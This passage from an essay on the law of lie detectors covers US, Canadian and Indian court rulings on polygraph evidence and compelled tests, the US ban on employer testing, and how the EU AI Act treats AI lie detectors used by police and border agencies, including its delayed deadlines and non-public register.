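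The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule by eight votes to one. The eight justices agreed that there was no scientific consensus on the polygraph's reliability, since estimates of its accuracy ranged from 87 percent down to a coin toss. Justice Clarence Thomas added that jurors might defer to the examiner instead of deciding for themselves whom to believe, although in the American system "the jury is the lie detector". He also argued that trials would get sidetracked by disputes about the examiner's questions and qualifications.

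Only four of the nine justices supported these two extra reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy and three others accepted the reliability argument but thought the jury argument was based on too low an opinion of jurors. They also doubted that a complete ban was wise.

Canada's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *R v Béland* (1987), by five votes to two, but for different reasons. Two men accused of planning a robbery wanted to use polygraph results to show that they were telling the truth and the witness against them was not. The majority held that this would break several ordinary rules of evidence, including the rule against "oath-helping" (calling evidence only to show that a witness is believable) and the rule excluding a witness's earlier out-of-court statements. The majority also thought that judges and juries could assess credibility without an expert.

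If an AI lie detector proved highly accurate, the main American reason for excluding polygraph evidence would not apply to it, but most of the Canadian reasons would, because they do not depend on accuracy.

### Does exclusion protect defendants?

In all three cases, the defence wanted the court to hear the result. Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter in *Scheffer*, argued that the ban denied defendants a fair chance to prove their innocence. He pointed to studies in which truthful people failed the polygraph more often than liars passed it, which would make a pass more trustworthy than a failure.

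Even without that advantage, a passed test could matter. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 5 percent chance that a defendant is innocent, and that 78 percent of truthful people pass the test, compared with 22 percent of liars. These are the rates from the example of 100 people at the start, for a test with an accuracy index (A) of 0.86. After a pass, the chance of innocence is:

0.05 × 0.78 ÷ (0.05 × 0.78 + 0.95 × 0.22) ≈ 16 percent

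Some jurors would see that as a reasonable doubt, so exclusion may sometimes help convict an innocent person. But the calculation assumes the test works as well in real cases as in the laboratory, and the defendant took it only once. If the test's errors were independent, a guilty defendant who privately took three tests would have about a 52 percent chance of passing at least one, and could keep quiet about the others. Scheffer's case was stronger because he took only one test, given by a government examiner.

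Exclusion also has gaps that hurt defendants. Some US states admit polygraph results if both sides agree before the test, and Emmanuel Mervilus lost more than three years of his life after signing such an agreement. The military rule in *Scheffer* excludes results even when both sides want them.

The larger gap in protection is in police interviews. A court can exclude a failed polygraph test but still admit a confession the suspect made after police told him he had failed. Peter Reilly and Christopher Tapp confessed to killings they had not committed after police told them they had failed polygraph tests. A rule about what juries may hear applies only at trial, too late to prevent such confessions.

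### Bans on testing workers

A ban on testing applies at an earlier stage than a ban on using the results as evidence. The United States passed a ban on testing only after more than 25 years of bills and hearings. The American Polygraph Association (1988) recalled in its journal that Congress had alternated between opposing the government's use of the polygraph in intelligence work and opposing its use by private companies. The law that passed dealt only with private companies.

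The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or job applicants. The ban covers lie detectors in general, so an employer probably can't avoid it by replacing the polygraph with eye-tracking software.

Workers and job applicants can sue an employer who breaks this law, according to J. J. Keller's *Fact Sheet 36 Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*. The U.S. Congress let them waive their rights only as part of a signed settlement of a legal claim, so they can't sign those rights away in an employment contract. This addresses a weakness of "voluntary" testing, since people who need a job will rarely refuse what an employer asks.

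The law makes exceptions for security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs. Other private employers can request a test when investigating a specific loss, such as a theft. J. J. Keller explains that the employer must first tell the employee what incident it is investigating and why it reasonably suspects them. These rules roughly follow the scientific evidence, since the polygraph performs best in tests about a known event and worst in general screening, which the law forbids for most private companies.

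Congress exempted federal, state and local government from the Act entirely, and *29 U.S.C. § 2006* (2024) still contained this exemption. A police force can therefore use a polygraph to screen an applicant for a job as a clerk, which a supermarket can't do when hiring a cashier. The federal government can also test the employees of defence contractors for counterintelligence purposes.

### India's ban on compelled tests

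In *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (2010), the Supreme Court of India protected suspects rather than workers. The case concerned three techniques that police had used on suspects: the polygraph; a brain test, in which scalp electrodes are used to detect a response when the person recognises a detail of the crime; and narcoanalysis, in which the person is injected with sodium pentothal, an anaesthetic that lowers inhibitions, and questioned by a psychologist.

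The court ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo any of the three tests. The police could legally order medical examinations, but the court did not count these tests among them. It treated the results as testimony because they reveal what a person knows, unlike a blood sample, which is physical evidence. India's constitution protects people from being forced to testify against themselves, and the court extended this protection to witnesses and suspects during an investigation.

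A person may still volunteer for a test, but the result is inadmissible even then, because people have no conscious control over their responses. India's Supreme Court also required the police to follow guidelines that the National Human Rights Commission had published in 2000. Someone who volunteers for a lie detector test must have access to a lawyer and must consent in front of a magistrate. The magistrate has to consider how long the police have held the person and how they have questioned them. An independent body, such as a hospital, then records the test with a lawyer present.

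These rules set a stricter standard for consent than the US National Security Agency does when it tells applicants that its test is voluntary. But they leave a gap, because prosecutors can use evidence that the police find with the help of a voluntary test. If a suspect under sodium pentothal reveals where a knife is buried, prosecutors can use the knife as evidence, though not the suspect's statement on its own. The police therefore still have a reason to press suspects to volunteer.

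The court discussed the polygraph's weaknesses but based its decision mainly on the right to silence and mental privacy. A perfectly accurate AI lie detector would therefore face the same objection, and arguably a stronger one, because it would reveal more of what people wanted to keep to themselves.

### Rules against relying on a failed test alone

Other rules allow agencies and employers to test people but not to act on a failed test without more evidence. In England and Wales, the authorities can't send a released offender back to prison just for failing a test. In the United States, a private employer who tests a worker after a theft needs additional supporting evidence before dismissing them. Spencer Abraham, the US Energy Secretary, said in 2003 that his department followed a rule of this kind when it screened its staff.

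There is little evidence on whether agencies obey such rules, and what exists is not reassuring. Between 1994 and 2001, FBI examiners concluded that more than 1,800 applicants who had disclosed nothing damaging were deceptive. If the FBI rejected them because of the test, it had little evidence against them except the chart and the examiner's impression. A rule about dismissals also doesn't stop an agency from leaving people in limbo, as the CIA did with officers whose results were unresolved.

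An agency can also satisfy the rule easily. Officials themselves say that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor breach. Suppose that 90 percent (an invented figure) of the 1,598 loyal employees who fail the strict test in the National Research Council's example have a breach to admit. The agency could then find "additional evidence" against about 1,440 loyal employees.

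To give real protection, the rule would have to require evidence about the same matter from a source other than the test session. The British rule falls short because a probation officer can act on what the offender tells the examiner. But the officer can at least check an admission such as having met a child. The National Research Council found no written standards at US agencies, so outsiders can't easily check how those agencies apply their rules.

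### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and classifies others as *high-risk*, meaning they are legal but their makers and users have extra duties. The high-risk list includes AI that police use "as polygraphs or similar tools", according to Statewatch's *High-risk systems under the AI Act*. A matching entry covers migration, asylum and border control. Both entries apply only where EU or national law already permits the tool, so a country can still ban it.

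The European Commission's guidance gives examples that closely resemble the systems border agencies have tried. *Migration, asylum and border control management* describes one high-risk system that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an interview and gives the border guard a "supplementary credibility indicator". Another analyses the voices of visa applicants. For police, the Commission lists software that judges a suspect's credibility from tiny facial expressions, or from eye movements and pupil size.

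The European Commission also treats some software that checks facts as high-risk, including systems that assess whether an asylum seeker's story is plausible, look for important discrepancies with earlier statements, or infer a person's region of origin from their speech, as Germany's dialect software does. A program that only highlights word-for-word differences between two statements is exempt, unless it also identifies which differences matter.

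A small difference in what a system does can sometimes decide whether it is high-risk or exempt. The European Commission would not count software as a lie detector if it transcribes a police interview and marks where the suspect's voice became higher or faster without drawing a conclusion about honesty. An officer who thinks a higher voice means a lie will draw that conclusion anyway. The Commission warns that such software might still be an emotion recognition system, a separate high-risk category.

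The only related use that the Act bans is emotion recognition in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, as European Commission guidance confirms. Even in those settings, the ban may not cover every lie detector. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the ban mentions only emotions, whereas the Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions. An employer could argue that its software detects deception, not emotion, though this argument is weaker if the software looks for signs of fear or stress.

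The ban applies only in workplaces and schools, so it does not protect suspects in police stations or travellers at borders, most of whom have less power to refuse than an office worker. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European version of the Pentagon's Polygraph Next.

### Which duties apply in December 2026?

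The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force a week earlier and postponed them. Its stated reasons were that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules.

| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
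| Transparency rules, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, including lie detectors for police and border agencies | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for unchanged systems that public authorities were already using | 2 August 2030 |
| Duties for AI in the EU's large shared databases, such as the one for visas | 31 December 2030 |

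The last date comes from the FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the start date of the transparency rules comes from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

As of December 2026, the makers and users of a police or border lie detector do not yet have to meet the Act's main requirements, which include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping logs and ensuring human oversight. Other laws still apply. The Intercept's reporter, for example, used European data protection law to find out what iBorderCtrl had concluded about her.

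The postponement also benefits companies that sell early, because the European Union applies the rules according to when the first unit of a model went on the market. If a company sells a single lie detector to a police force before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without changing the design or getting it certified, and public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A company that significantly improves its software loses this advantage, so the rule may encourage agencies to keep an older and less accurate version.

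### A register that the public can't read

The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, most of which anyone will be able to look up. The European Commission's *Article 49* puts police, migration and border systems in a separate section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The Act therefore requires no public registration of the lie detectors that police and border agencies use.

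The secret entries are also shorter than the public ones. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what each entry must contain. The table compares the requirements for most high-risk systems with those for police and border systems.

| Information | Most high-risk systems | Police and border systems |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the maker and the system | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes |
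| What data the system uses and how it works | Yes | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No |
| Name of the public body using it | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of its effects on fundamental rights | Yes | No |
| Summary of its effects on data protection | Yes | No |

The entries have no field for the error rate in real use. An official reading the secret register could learn that a border agency has a lie detector and what it is for, but not how often it wrongly flags honest travellers.

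It is unclear whether the duty to register has already begun. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty is in the fifth. But the first section defines which systems are high-risk, so there is probably nothing to register until December 2027.

People could use a published description to beat the system. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the questions or the exact signals the software measures secret, but a poor one for hiding that an agency uses the system at all, since every traveller who sits in front of it will find out.

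### What outside reviewers could and could not do

The courts and lawmakers behind these rules often relied on independent scientists. The US Office of Technology Assessment published its review of the polygraph in 1983, five years before Congress restricted its use by private employers. In *Scheffer*, the government quoted that review, which found that the polygraph did better than chance in criminal investigations but with "error rates that could be considered significant". The Supreme Court of India cited a 2004 review by the British Psychological Society and the National Research Council's 2003 report, which may have helped suspects in India more than most of the American employees it was about.

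Reviewers could not stop a programme themselves. The Department of Energy cut its screening, and the US airport behaviour programme ended, only after Congress intervened. Outsiders also could not force agencies to disclose everything, as with the CIA's classified research and the iBorderCtrl documents that Patrick Breyer sued for.

An agency can accept a review's findings for one purpose and disregard them for another. In the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Edward G. Scheffer*, the government's lawyer, Michael Dreeben, began by citing "inherent doubts about the reliability of polygraph evidence". At the time, the Defense Department was using polygraphs to vet people for access to secrets. Justice Kennedy remarked on the inconsistency, but the case did not require the government to resolve it.

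### Who can use each safeguard

A safeguard is worth more to someone who can enforce it personally than to someone who has to hope that an official will.

| Person | Main protection | Who can enforce it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant in the US | Most courts exclude the result | The defendant, by objecting at trial | Agreements signed before the test and confessions made after it |
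| Private employee in the US | A ban on most tests | The employee, by suing | Security firms, drug companies and investigations of a specific loss |
| Suspect or witness in India | A ban on compelled tests | The person, by refusing | Evidence that police find through a voluntary test |
| Applicant for a US security clearance | The agency's own rules | Mostly the agency | The applicant can refuse only by giving up the job |
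| Traveller or asylum seeker in the EU | Duties for high-risk AI | Mostly regulators, from December 2027 | Older systems have until 2030, and the register is secret |

The last two rows, where the safeguards are weakest, cover the people agencies screen. Lie detectors are least accurate in screening, where most of the people they flag are honest.

The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator and ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but an asylum seeker facing deportation may not have the time or a lawyer to do this. Asylum seekers can usually appeal against a refusal, but a judge who reads that an applicant was "not credible" may not realise that a machine's score influenced the official who wrote it.

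### The agencies' case for exemptions

Agencies have serious arguments for treating these people differently. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted one of them in *Scheffer*, saying that using polygraphs outside court has "less severe consequences" than using them as evidence in a criminal trial. A court can send a defendant to prison, whereas an applicant who fails a polygraph can look for another job. A conviction also requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but an agency can reject an applicant without proving that the applicant is a spy.

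Agencies also argue that a single spy can do enormous damage, so they would rather turn away many loyal applicants than hire one disloyal one. They add that tests lead people to admit things that background checks miss. Congress seems to have found such arguments persuasive in 1988, since it exempted the government completely.

The argument about consequences is fair for someone who applies for one government job among many. It is much weaker for a scientist or intelligence officer whose career depends on a clearance, and it fails for asylum seekers, because sending a refugee back to a country where they face torture is worse than most criminal sentences. The Supreme Court of India rejected the distinction between criminal and other cases. It banned compelled tests in both, because the results can harm people in ways other than punishment.

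The argument about the harm a spy can do depends on the test catching spies, and with a lenient threshold it misses most of them. A strict threshold would turn away many good applicants for each spy, and an agency could probably keep out more spies by spending the money on investigating people's contacts and finances. Admissions are a better reason to keep testing, but although they justify asking the questions, they don't justify trusting the test result when someone admits nothing.

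Most of the safeguards that defendants and private employees have would also place little burden on agencies. An agency could tell applicants what it suspects them of, let them see the result and respond to it, and have someone outside the agency review any rejection based on a failed test. It could also publish how often its tests are wrong without revealing the questions.
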